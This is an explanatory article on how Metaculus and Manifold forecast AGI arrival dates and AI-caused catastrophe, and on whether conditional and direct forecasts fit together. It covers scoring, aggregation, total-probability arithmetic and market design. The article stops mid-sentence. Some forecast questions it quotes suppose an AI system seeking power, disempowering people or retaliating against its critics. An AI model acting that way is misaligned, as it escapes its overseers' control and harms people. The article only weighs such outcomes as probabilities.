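# AGI timelines and AI catastrophe on forecasting platforms: conditional questions and whether the forecasts fit together

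## The two kinds of forecast and the arithmetic that joins them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, unlike earlier systems, which each did one task or a few. Much of the public interest in AGI concerns when it will arrive and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasting platforms collect predictions on both questions. On these websites, anyone can enter a probability for a future event, and the site records how the predictions turn out.

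The platforms mostly treat AGI timelines and AI catastrophe separately. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AGI arrives. A direct catastrophe forecast is the probability of catastrophe by some date, with no condition about AGI. A conditional forecast, written P(A|B), connects them by giving the probability of A if B happens. Once two of these three forecasts are fixed, the rules of probability limit what the third can be.

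### How the platforms turn many opinions into one number

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin co-founded Metaculus. Members answer a question by moving a slider to the probability they believe, and they can revise it until the question closes. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they don't buy shares or stake money, though some tournaments pay cash prizes.

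Metaculus' scoring gives members a reason to be honest. According to its *Scores FAQ*, every score on the site derives from the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Such a rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster can expect her best average score by entering exactly what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event is 80% likely. On the site's Baseline scale, where an entry of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, an entry of 80% gains her 68 points if the event happens and loses her 132 if it does not, for an expected gain of 28. If she enters 90%, her expected gain drops to 21, and at 99% she can expect to lose 34. Metaculus accepts no entry below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so a member who thinks the chance of human extinction this century is one in a million can enter nothing lower than one in a thousand.

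From these entries the site computes its Community Prediction, the figure that others quote. It keeps only each member's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the weight on either side. In a Metaculus example that leaves out the weights, three members forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the site displays 60%. If the member at 60% withdraws, the figure falls to 50%, halfway between the other two.

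The weights favour recent forecasts so heavily that, on a question with 1,800 forecasts, the newest sixty or so carry half of the total weight. A modest number of active members can therefore move the combined forecast. Metaculus also automatically withdraws forecasts that have not been updated for a set period, by default 10% of the question's lifetime. This helps little on questions about AGI, which stay open until about 2200, because a tenth of their lifetime is eighteen years.

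On a question about a date, each member builds a probability curve from up to five bell-shaped components, and Metaculus merges the curves into one for the community. The page displays the merged curve's median, the date by which half of the probability has accumulated, along with the corresponding dates for 25% and 75%. Where the range has an open upper end, members may also put probability on dates beyond it, and they have to put any probability that AGI will never arrive there too.

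Manifold is a market where users create questions and trade shares in the answers using mana, a play currency they can't convert into cash. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of 75%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Manifold fills each order first from limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated probability, and then from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades from a pool of mana. When the pool is small, one large bet can move the probability a lot. Manifold also ran real-money sweepstakes for a time, but told its investors in March 2025 that it had shut them down and returned to play money.

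The platforms also differ in who declares the outcome. Only administrators can do so on Metaculus, while on Manifold the market's creator decides and moderators overrule in exceptional cases. Manifold's moderators or staff can also cancel a market by resolving it as N/A, in which case traders get their mana back and lose any profit they had already taken.

A Metaculus figure is the median of members' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more, while a Manifold price depends on how much mana each trader commits. This difference alone can produce different numbers for the same question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies a Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026 it had 23 traders and an "expected" date in 2036, whereas the Metaculus median three months later was October 2032. The traders may have been more sceptical, but an expected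 date is also a mean, and a small probability on the last decades of the century moves a mean later while barely changing a median.

### The timeline questions

Most of the timeline forecasts that people cite come from two Metaculus questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened in January, and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) followed in August. Each question requires the system to pass four tests, and the forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares the two sets.

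For weakly general AI, the system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance examination, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
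- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question on the first general AI system sets a higher bar:

- the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges whose instructions are to unmask the machine;
- the system must be able to assemble, with suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent;
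- it must score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-answering dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built;
- it must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only its best answer to each counting.

On Metaculus, "AGI" means a system that passes one of these lists, and people dispute whether either list captures what they mean by the word.

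On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' own list of AGI questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, with about 1,900. The median for weakly general AI had been 19 April 2027 in August 2025, so it moved sixteen months later over the next eleven months. The median for the general system shifted mostly before then, from April 2030 in early 2025 to July 2032 by August 2025, and has moved only three months later since.

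Both forecasts spread widely around their medians. In August 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance to a general system arriving before 28 November 2027 and another 25% to one arriving after December 2041. It gave 1.4% to dates beyond 2199, and the corresponding figure for weakly general AI was 2.3%. Both figures include the possibility that nobody ever builds such a system.

### The catastrophe questions

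The older of the two main direct catastrophe forecasts is the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which covers extinction from any cause. A member, jzima (2017), posted it in November of that year. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the Community Prediction was 1%.

In August 2024 another member, lbiii (2024), posed the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. In October 2025 its 76 forecasters put the probability at 2%. The question is narrower than jzima's because AI has to be the cause, but wider because it can resolve YES even if a few thousand people survive.

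A copy of Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* from January 2025, in the question's first months, showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% for the same 44 forecasts. If we ignore the recency weights, half of the forecasts were at 1% or lower, so the other half must have averaged about 37%. At least a large minority of the forecasters therefore thought the danger was grave, although a median of 1% might suggest rough agreement that it is slight. The median would have been the same if everyone in that minority had entered 99%.

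The severity a question specifies matters as much as the cause. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the human population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. Such a fall would also be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, and forecasters thought it 35 times as likely as extinction.

### From arrival dates to a total risk

Let C be a catastrophe before 2100, in whatever sense a particular question gives the word. Now sort the possible histories of the century by when AGI arrives. Some belong to A₁, in which it arrives before 2030, some to A₂, in which it arrives between 2030 and 2039, and so on through the last arrival period, Aₖ. The histories in which no AGI arrives before 2100 go into a class of their own, N. Each history belongs to exactly one class. The histories that contain a catastrophe therefore split among the same classes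 without overlap, and their probabilities add:

P(C) = P(C and A₁) + P(C and A₂) + … + P(C and Aₖ) + P(C and N)

The definition of conditional probability is P(C|A₁) = P(C and A₁) / P(A₁). Multiplying both sides by P(A₁) turns the first term of the sum into P(A₁) × P(C|A₁), and the same step works for the others. The result is the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(A₁) × P(C|A₁) + … + P(Aₖ) × P(C|Aₖ) + P(N) × P(C|N)

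The total risk is the average of the conditional risks, each weighted by the chance that its condition comes true. A total calculated this way, rather than forecast directly, is an implied total risk.

The weights come from the timeline forecast. The probability that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2039 is the probability that it arrives before 2040 minus the probability that it arrives before 2030, and both are on the cumulative curve on the Metaculus page. The conditional risks need a separate source, such as the Metaculus question on how the risk varies with AGI's arrival date.

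The last term, for N, is easy to forget. In jzima's question it covers every nuclear war, pandemic or asteroid that ends humanity in a century without AGI. Any extinction that comes before AGI falls under N, because nobody would be left to build AGI. In lbiii's question the term is probably smaller but not zero, because an AI system that fails the Metaculus tests might still do enormous harm.

Sometimes a full set of conditional risks is not available, and a cruder relation has to serve. Let A be the arrival of AGI before some date. Since no probability is negative, the catastrophes that follow such an arrival cannot be more probable than all catastrophes together:

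P(C) ≥ P(A) × P(C|A)

The conditional risk P(C|A) can be at most P(C) / P(A). In August 2025 the timeline community gave a 75% chance of a general AI system before December 2041. Two months later lbiii's forecasters gave a 2% chance of AI causing the population to collapse below 5,000 people before 2100. Someone who accepts both figures can put the chance of such a collapse, given AGI by December 2041, no higher than 2% / 0.75, or about 2.7%.

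All of this requires C to be the same event, with the same deadline, throughout. For example, a sum meant to match a forecast of extinction can't use a conditional risk of "existential catastrophe", because that term also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### One forecaster's numbers

In 2022, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who writes on AI risk, worked through the calculation using his own beliefs about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at any time. For each arrival period, he gave a rough probability and the risk of catastrophe given arrival in that period.

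| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The sum matches the overall risk of about 50% that he started from. This only checks his arithmetic, because he chose the conditional figures to roughly express views he already held. His arrival weights add up to 100% without a separate entry for AGI never arriving, so that possibility is either included in "after 2060" or given no weight.

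Each period contributes its risk times its weight, so the period after 2060 accounts for the largest share of the total because of its large weight, even though it has the lowest risk on his list. The conditional risks run only from 45% to 65%, so the total must lie in that range whatever the weights, and a forecaster can change his timeline a great deal with little effect on the total. For example, moving 20 points of probability from "after 2060" to the 2030s would raise it by just two points, to 52.45%. When a period passes without AGI, its weight drops to zero and the other weights scale up to sum to 100%. Without the first row, the remaining products sum to 49.80% and their weights to 99%, which gives a total of 50.3%.

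### Contradiction and tension

A set of probabilities is coherent if one person could hold all of them at once without breaking the rules of probability. Lifland's set is coherent. A total risk of 30% would have been a strict contradiction of his table, whatever else he believed about AI, because the total is an average of the conditional risks and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. A person who gives AGI a 75% chance by 2041, catastrophe a 10% chance if that happens, and catastrophe only a 2% chance overall contradicts themselves in the same way, since 75% of 10% is already 7.5%.

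Many apparent contradictions on the platforms are weaker than this. In the autumn of 2025, the crowds on the two direct catastrophe questions put extinction from any cause at 1% and an AI-caused fall in the human population to below 5,000 at 2%. The second figure can be higher because some people might survive such a collapse. By the inequality above, the two figures are consistent if extinction before 2100 follows at most half of those collapses. That extra belief may seem more or less plausible, but nothing rules it out. Rounding loosens the requirement further. If the 1% stands for 1.4% and the 2% for 1.5%, some people need to survive in only about 7% of collapses. When forecasts are in tension like this, it is useful to ask what a person would have to believe to hold both.

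A crowd's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even when every forecaster is coherent. Imagine three forecasters who think that catastrophe can come only through AGI. Ann gives AGI a 90% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance if AGI arrives, so her total risk is 9%. Ben says 50% and 50%, for a total of 25%. Carl says 10% and 90%, for a total of 9%. The median for AGI and the median for catastrophe given AGI are both 50%, and their product is 25%, but the median total risk is 9%. The medians therefore break the inequality, although each forecaster satisfies it. Means do not help much here. The average total risk is about 14%, while the product of the other two averages is again 25%. The gap remains because a plain average gives Carl's 90% the same weight as Ann's 10%, although Carl thinks AGI is unlikely.

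When the Metaculus medians stood at April 2026 for weakly general AI and January 2031 for the stronger system, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* noted that they were 57 months apart, whereas a separate Metaculus question on the length of that gap had a median of about 26 months. One commenter replied that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians, even if the same people answer all three questions and each person is consistent. Others suggested that different people may have answered each question, that some may not have known the other questions existed, and that some may have forgotten to update. Metaculus also warns that when it splits a question into mutually exclusive outcomes, the community's probabilities for those outcomes need not sum to 100%. Arrival periods are mutually exclusive, so anyone who takes their weights from a question split this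 way, rather than from a single curve, should first check the total.

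## Questions that ask about catastrophe given AGI

Applying the law of total probability requires a conditional risk for each arrival period, and only a handful of questions supply anything like one. Each asks how likely a catastrophe is if AGI, or something close to it, has arrived. Between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold ranged from 1% to 50%. Much of that spread comes from the wording. The questions differ in how bad the outcome has to be, how long after AGI it may come, and what the platform does with a forecast if AGI doesn't arrive.

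### Risk by date of arrival

Lifland's table of arrival periods was his own entry in a poll he opened in September 2022 (elifland, *Forecasting thread*, 2022). He knew of many surveys about AI timelines or the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, but none that asked how the risk varies with the timeline. He thought this question was extremely important for choosing between ways to reduce the risk. He invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where AI risk is often discussed, to add their forecasts. One reader asked which definition of AGI he was using, and nobody in the thread gave one.

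Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) opened on 8 October 2022, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the thread about it two days later. It divides the periods where Lifland did, except that its last period stops at the end of 2099, while his had no end. It also gives the definition the reader had asked about. AGI counts as arriving when the Metaculus question on the first general AI system resolves, so the condition in each row is that some system passes that question's four tests between the stated dates.

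| AGI arrives | Lifland, September 2022 | Metaculus, early 2025 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | – | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 55% | 29% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 45% | 8% | 15% |

The figures in the November column are probably the community's, because 28% for the 2030s is almost exactly what the community had given earlier in the year. But Metaculus displayed them under the heading "My Prediction", which normally labels a member's own entry, so one member could have entered them. The 50% for arrival before 2025 may not be a real forecast, since the slider starts at 50%.

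In both sets of Metaculus figures, the risk falls much more steeply with later AGI arrival than in Lifland's estimates. Lifland thought AGI after 2060 would be about three quarters as dangerous as AGI in the late 2020s. The Metaculus community put that ratio at less than one sixth in early 2025 and at three tenths in November. Its estimates for the two latest arrival periods also changed most during 2025, and the last one nearly doubled, while its estimates for the late 2020s and the 2030s hardly changed.

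Forecasters have substantive reasons for expecting an early AGI to be more dangerous, but the question's closing date, 1 January 2125, may account for part of the slope. If a row counts any catastrophe up to then, AGI that arrives at the end of 2029 has 95 years to cause one, while AGI that arrives at the end of 2099 has only 25. A forecaster who thought both equally dangerous per year would still enter a lower figure for the later one. The effect is small for forecasters who expect the danger to pass within a decade or so of AGI's arrival, but large for those who expect a slow loss of human control.

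That closing date also makes the figures hard to combine with direct forecasts, most of which have a deadline of 2100. A catastrophe in 2110 would count here but not on jzima's extinction question or lbiii's question about a collapse to 5,000 people. The rows also leave out cases where AGI arrives after 2099 or never.

Some outcomes would be hard to resolve. If humanity survived but lost most of its potential, people in 2125 could observe the loss but not whether it was permanent. Most members who have entered a forecast will be dead by then, so their scores can hardly be their motivation. Each row's conditional forecast no longer applies once its period ends without AGI. That had already happened to the row for arrival before 2025 when it stood at 50% in November.

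### Extinction within five years

*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a narrower question that opened on Metaculus in July 2024 as part of a themed week in which members forecast what the world would look like five years after AGI. The condition is again the resolution of the question on the first general AI system, but the outcome must be human extinction within five years.

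In October 2024, the Metaculus Community Prediction was 1%, with 70 forecasters. It rose to 7% by early 2025 and was back down to 2% on 28 October 2025, with 142 forecasters. Nothing in the question's wording explains these swings, which probably arise because the forecasters fall into two groups with very different views. In October 2024 the median was 1.0% but the mean was 13.2%, a gap similar to the one on lbiii's question. When few forecasts lie between the two groups, a slight shift in the balance can make the median jump. Metaculus also weights recent forecasts more heavily, and the newest fifteen or so of the 142 carry half of the total weight. A few pessimists who update in the same month can therefore raise the figure several-fold, even if no one else changes their forecast.

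The closing date is a problem for this question too. Forecasting ends on 1 January 2036, so the full five years fit only if AGI arrives before January 2031. In July 2026, the community's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, which would put the end of the five years in October 2037. If AGI arrives on the median date, Metaculus will have to extend or annul the question. Members who read the closing date strictly are therefore forecasting what follows an AGI that arrives before 2031, while others may ignore the date and forecast what follows AGI at any time. The figures in the table above give quite different risks for these two readings.

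Read strictly, will_aldred's question can be compared with the row for 2025 to 2029, because both concern an early AGI. In the autumn of 2025, the row stood at 50% for existential catastrophe and the question at 2% for extinction within five years of AGI. The two forecasts are consistent, since extinction within five years is one kind of existential catastrophe. But someone who accepts both must think that at most one in 25 of the existential catastrophes that follow an early AGI would be an extinction within five years. In the rest, some people would survive or extinction would take longer.

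Lifland's views give some support to the idea that the end would come slowly. When a reader asked whether a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would always cause an existential catastrophe, he replied that he was not confident the first such system would be enough, especially on a weak definition of AGI. The dangerous system might come later, but Metaculus members do not expect a long wait. In November 2025 another question on the site had a median of 28.7 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than people. If the wait after the first general AI system is no longer than that, a five-year window would usually include the arrival of superintelligence and a couple of years afterwards. Slowness alone therefore does not easily explain 24 cases out of 25, and anyone who accepts both numbers must also expect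 many existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

Another question from the same themed week covers losses short of extinction. In October 2024, 28 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) gave a median of 8.84 billion, with half of the probability between 8.22 and 9.36 billion. They put 3.0% on a population below 5 billion, which would mean the loss of more than a third of the people now alive. The organisers framed the week around worlds where people survive, so this 3.0% is probably in addition to the chance of extinction. Even so, it is much smaller than the 50% chance of existential catastrophe. The members who entered 50% mostly have in mind something other than sudden mass death in the years right after AGI.

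### Conditional pairs

In February 2023 Metaculus introduced conditional pairs, a format for forecasting one event given another. Each pair joins two existing questions, called the parent and the child (Metaculus, 2023). Members forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves YES and once assuming it resolves NO. In the site's own example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the market in March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Members put the chance of this fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not.

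When the parent question resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that came true and discards the other. Suppose a member forecasts a 70% chance that Alphabet's value falls if Bing reaches the 5% mark, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If Bing misses the mark and Alphabet's value falls anyway, Metaculus scores only her 30% forecast.

This rule keeps members honest on both branches. Let p be the chance that the parent resolves YES, x the forecast on the YES branch and y the forecast on the NO branch. The expected score is

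p × (expected score of x if the parent happens) + (1 − p) × (expected score of y if it does not)

Only the first term contains x, and multiplying that term by p does not change which x makes it largest. Since the score is proper, the best x is the forecaster's true probability of the child given the parent. The same argument applies to y.

The probability of the parent question does affect how much care is worth taking. In the earlier scoring example, a member who believed 80% but entered 99% gave up 62 points on average. If the same forecast is on a branch with a 5% chance of occurring, the average loss falls to about three points. This scheme therefore gives members little reason to put effort into a question conditional on AGI arriving next year, even if it is the one people most want answered.

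The format makes some checks simple. The child question has its own Community Prediction, which by the law of total probability must lie between the two conditional figures. The chance of Alphabet's fall must therefore be between 44% and 56%, whatever the forecast on the Bing question. If that forecast were 25%, the chance of Alphabet's fall would have to be 47%.

A commenter on Manifold complained that a Metaculus conditional pair about human extinction by 2100 showed a higher figure than the plain extinction question, despite having the same resolution criteria. The two figures are consistent, because a condition that affects the probability must put one branch above the plain forecast and the other below it. The forecasts would contradict each other only if both branches were above it or both below it.

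The parent in a conditional pair must be a yes-or-no question, although Metaculus later allowed the child to be a date or a number. The two main AGI timeline questions ask for a date, so a pair about AGI needs a different parent, such as "Will AGI arrive before 2040?" The NO branch then combines AGI in 2041, AGI in 2090 and no AGI at all. Unlike the older grouped question, a single pair cannot show how risk varies over several arrival periods.

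Conditional pairs about AI risk tend to use conditions other than AGI. One on Metaculus asks about human extinction by 2100, conditional on whether OpenAI "solves alignment" before 30 June 2027, which roughly means finding a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In December 2024 it showed a community forecast of 1%, the same figure members gave jzima's question on extinction from any cause in November 2025. Forecasters seem to have thought that the condition made little difference, or the change was too small to show after rounding.

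The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, added four more pairs in August 2024. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), they came from a study in which 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters looked for the nearer events that would be most informative about AI risk. The child question in each pair is lbiii's, on whether AI will reduce the population to below 5,000 before 2100. None of the four parent questions is about the arrival of AGI, and the pairs had received little attention by early 2025.

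The same four topics appeared on Manifold as one market with eight answers, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*. These were its prices in May 2026:

| Event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |
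| Someone shuts an AI system down for power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| After an AI catastrophe before 2050, the response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

Both figures in the last row assume that a catastrophe happens, so they leave out the possibility that none does. The two figures in each of the other rows cover every case, so the overall risk must lie between them. It must be at least 13% according to the row on power-seeking and at most 13% according to the row on revenue, so anyone who accepts all six prices has to put the total at 13%. Allowing for rounding, they must also put the probability that revenue will keep doubling at 88% or more, and the probability that anyone will shut down a power-seeking system at 3% or less.

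Hardly anyone holds that combination of views. Two people had traded in the market, so its prices reflect only their few bets. Metaculus forecasters put the same event at 2%.

### How a market that cancels prices a conditional

Manifold users create conditional forecasts by adding a cancellation rule to an ordinary market. If AGI arrives by a stated date, the market continues and resolves YES or NO. If it doesn't, the market resolves N/A and traders get their mana back.

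The unsigned notes *Prediction Market Mysteries* use the 2008 American election to explain why the price in such a market is a conditional probability. Suppose people trade a share that pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and the exchange cancels all trades unless Hillary Clinton is the Democratic nominee. When deciding what to pay, traders can ignore every future in which she is not the nominee, because their trades would be cancelled. A price of 60 cents means that traders expect the Democrats to win in about 60% of the futures in which she is the nominee.

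A small bet shows the same thing for AGI. Suppose that a market asks whether AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2040 if AGI arrives by 2035, and that it stands at 40%. Nora buys 100 YES shares for 40 mana. (A real purchase would push the price up a little as she bought.)

| What happens | Nora receives | Her profit |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2035 | 40 | 0 |
| AGI by 2035, then the catastrophe | 100 | +60 |
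| AGI by 2035, no such catastrophe | 0 | −40 |

Write a for the chance of AGI by 2035 and d for the chance of the catastrophe given that AGI. Her expected profit is

a × (60d − 40(1 − d)) = a × (100d − 40)

She expects to break even if d is 40%, whatever a is. If she thinks d is 50%, she expects to gain 6 mana when a is 60% and 1 mana when a is 10%. Her choice between YES and NO therefore depends on d, and a only changes how much she expects to gain.

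The fair price equals d only because the market cancels if AGI fails to arrive. If it resolved NO instead, a YES share would pay only if AGI came and the catastrophe followed, and its fair price would be a × d. With a at 60% and d at 40%, that is 24% instead of 40%. Two markets with almost the same title can therefore have very different prices even when their traders agree on both probabilities, and only the resolution rules show which probability a price represents.

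*Prediction Market Mysteries* also describes a way to get the conditional probability without cancelling anything. People can trade a share that pays if both events happen against a share that pays if the condition happens, whether or not the other event does. The ratio of the two prices is the conditional probability by definition. In Nora's case, the shares would be worth 0.24 and 0.60, so the conditional probability would be 0.24 / 0.60, or 40%.

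Manifold's rules make the cancelling version less reliable. According to Manifold's old guide, a market's creator could declare N/A and reverse every trade in the site's early days. Now only moderators and staff can do this, and Manifold tells creators not to set up markets that depend on an N/A resolution being available, as conditional markets do. If nobody cancels Nora's market in 2035, a creator who has to choose an outcome may settle on NO, and Nora would lose a bet that was supposed to be off.

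Cancelling also takes back profits from sales. Suppose the price climbs to 60% in 2030 and Nora sells her shares for 60 mana, a gain of 20. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, Manifold subtracts the 20 mana from her balance. If she has already spent it, her balance can go negative. A trader who sells early at a profit therefore doesn't know for years whether she will keep it.

Some users proposed fixing this with "N/A shares", which would pay one mana if the market resolved N/A. Each market would then have three outcomes, and Manifold would not need to reverse any trades. In Nora's example, a YES share would be worth 0.24, a NO share 0.36 and an N/A share 0.40. One YES share plus 0.4 of an N/A share would cost 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. This bundle would pay 1 if AGI comes and the catastrophe follows, nothing if AGI comes without the catastrophe, and 0.40 if there is no AGI. These are the same payoffs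 as Nora's bet, and any profit from a sale would be final. In September 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 5% chance that the site would introduce such shares by the end of the year.

The long wait also lowers the return on correcting a price. If Nora thinks d is 50% and a is 60%, she expects her 40 mana to earn 6 by 2040, or about 1% a year. Few traders will lock up their stake for that when other markets pay out within weeks, so a mispriced conditional can stay mispriced. Manifold reduces the problem by offering interest-free loans against open positions, but only on markets with more than ten traders, which excludes obscure conditional markets.

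Nora could collect if she won, since nine tenths of humanity might survive the catastrophe in her market, but nobody could collect on extinction. In an extinction market, a YES share pays out only in futures without any traders, while NO pays in every future in which AGI arrives and the trader is alive to see the result. Someone who cared only about mana would buy NO at any price below one mana a share, and the probability would sink towards zero. Prices well above zero show that many traders are expressing an opinion instead of seeking a return. When Ihor Kendiukhov advertised several of his own Manifold markets in the LessWrong post *AI Doom Markets*, a commenter noted that such markets work as polls weighted by mana and advised caution in reading them.

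### Manifold's markets on doom after AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI will very probably cause human extinction, tried to avoid the payout problem with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. He set it to resolve N/A in 2027, so traders can't win by being right about extinction. They can buy YES, wait for other traders to become more worried, and sell at a higher price, but Manifold takes back the profit in 2027. Until then, they have the use of some extra mana.

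Another user built a similar conditional market on whether humanity will go extinct if someone develops superintelligence by 2030. It also resolves before the date in its question. In early 2025 it stood at 32%, while Yudkowsky's unconditional market stood at 13%, down from 21% in September 2023. A third market, on extinction by AI before 2030, stays open until the answer is known and stood at 5%. The higher price on Yudkowsky's market may reflect its early cancellation, which gives YES buyers something to gain. It may also reflect who trades there, since people who share his views are more likely to come across it. Prices alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations, and both also apply to the 32%.

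The condition also differs from the one on Metaculus. Superintelligence is more capable than the Metaculus general AI system, so a forecaster could consistently think extinction 7% likely within five years of the general AI system and 32% likely after superintelligence. Superintelligence by 2030 would also mean that progress had been very fast, so the price reflects the danger of hurried development as well as the danger of a powerful system.

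The Manifold market closest to the subject is "Doom if AGI by 2040?" Its price was 45% in March 2025, in December 2025 (as shown on the page for Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is*), and in April 2026. Over the same period there was a great deal of AI news, and the price of a market on whether AGI would retaliate against people who warn about AI fell from 19% to 3%. The unchanged 45% is therefore more likely a sign that nobody is trading than a sign of stable opinion. "Doom" is also a loose word, and Manifold lets creators use their own judgment in resolving their markets. The 45% deserves very little weight as an estimate of conditional risk.

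The market on researchers' opinions is more carefully designed. Traders bet on what AI researchers' median p(doom) will be once AGI exists, where p(doom) means the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad. AGI here is an AI that does AI research better than the average human researcher who works without AI. If people survive, a survey can settle the question and the winners can collect. In December 2025 the market's 16 traders gave an 84% chance that the median would be above 5%, 68% that it would be above 10% and 25% that it would be above 20%, which makes 10% to 20% the most likely range. They expected researchers to be more worried after AGI than they were in Katja Grace's 2022 survey, where the medians were 5% for an extremely bad outcome and between 5% and 10% for extinction, depending on the question.

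That figure is a forecast of other people's opinions. It counts only worlds in which researchers are around to answer, so a fast extinction would remove the worlds where the worry was most justified. Asking about opinions makes the question resolvable, but it leaves out the catastrophe itself.

Another market lists joint outcomes instead of using conditions, so no moderator has to cancel anything. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?* had 42 traders, far more than the market with eight conditions. They gave 24% to AGI not being developed by then and 20% to AGI being developed and turning out "unfriendly/unaligned". The first figure implies a 76% chance of AGI by 2040, close to the 75% chance by December 2041 that Metaculus members gave in August 2025. Using the ratio method, dividing 20% by 76% gives about a 26% chance that AGI is unaligned, given that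 it arrives by 2040.

However, traders priced each answer separately, and the prices are inconsistent. One answer, that people use AGI in longevity research without significant advances, stood at 82%. People can only use AGI if it has been developed, so the price should have been at most 76%. Traders may have read the answer as "AGI brings no significant advances", because the answer that it does stood at 18% and the two prices add up to exactly 100%. If a reader divides one loosely traded price by another, errors like this in either price distort the result. An unaligned AGI also might not cause a catastrophe, so the 26% is at best a rough upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from misalignment, and it does not cover harm done by people using an obedient AGI.

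### Questions that suppose the catastrophe

Some older Metaculus questions instead suppose that a catastrophe has happened and ask whether AI caused it. The Ragnarök Question Series defines a global catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. It then asks whether such a catastrophe, if one occurs this century, will result mainly from the deployment of AI systems. In early 2025 the median was about 40%, with a quarter of forecasters below 15% and a quarter above 75%. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 27%, with 433 forecasters, three times as many as had answered will_aldred's question.

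Multiplying this by the chance of the catastrophe gives the chance of one caused by AI. With 35% for the catastrophe and 27% for AI as its cause, the product is about 9%. The Metaculus tests for AGI play no part in the calculation. To get from here to the risk given AGI, one needs Bayes' rule:

P(C|A) = P(A|C) × P(C) / P(A)

Here C is the AI-caused catastrophe and A is the arrival of AGI. The series gives P(C) but not P(A|C), the chance that AGI had already arrived when the catastrophe happened. If every such catastrophe requires AGI, P(A|C) is 100%. If weaker systems could cause one, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon, P(A|C) is lower, and so is the risk that AGI adds.

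Other questions assume that a catastrophe has happened. One is whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. In early 2025 the median forecast was 50%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 15% to 87.5%. Another is whether extinction would follow within twenty years if the population fell below 400 million from any cause. In October 2025, 44 forecasters put the probability at 22%. A third is when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300. The median from 71 forecasters, also in October 2025, was February 2046, with a quarter of the probability before May 2033 and a quarter after 2086.

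A commenter on Manifold combined a chain of such questions to defend a market probability of 14% for human extinction before 2030. At that time Metaculus members gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the beginning of 2027, a 48% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, and a 50% chance that the transition to a world with superintelligence would go badly. They also gave a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people and a 40% chance of extinction after a population fall of that size. The product is 3.6%, but the commenter thought the true figure was much higher because the events are correlated. For instance, if AGI comes quickly, superintelligence is more likely to follow quickly too.

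The objection about correlation is right, though it doesn't settle which way the error runs. A chain of this kind is valid only if each probability supposes everything before it:

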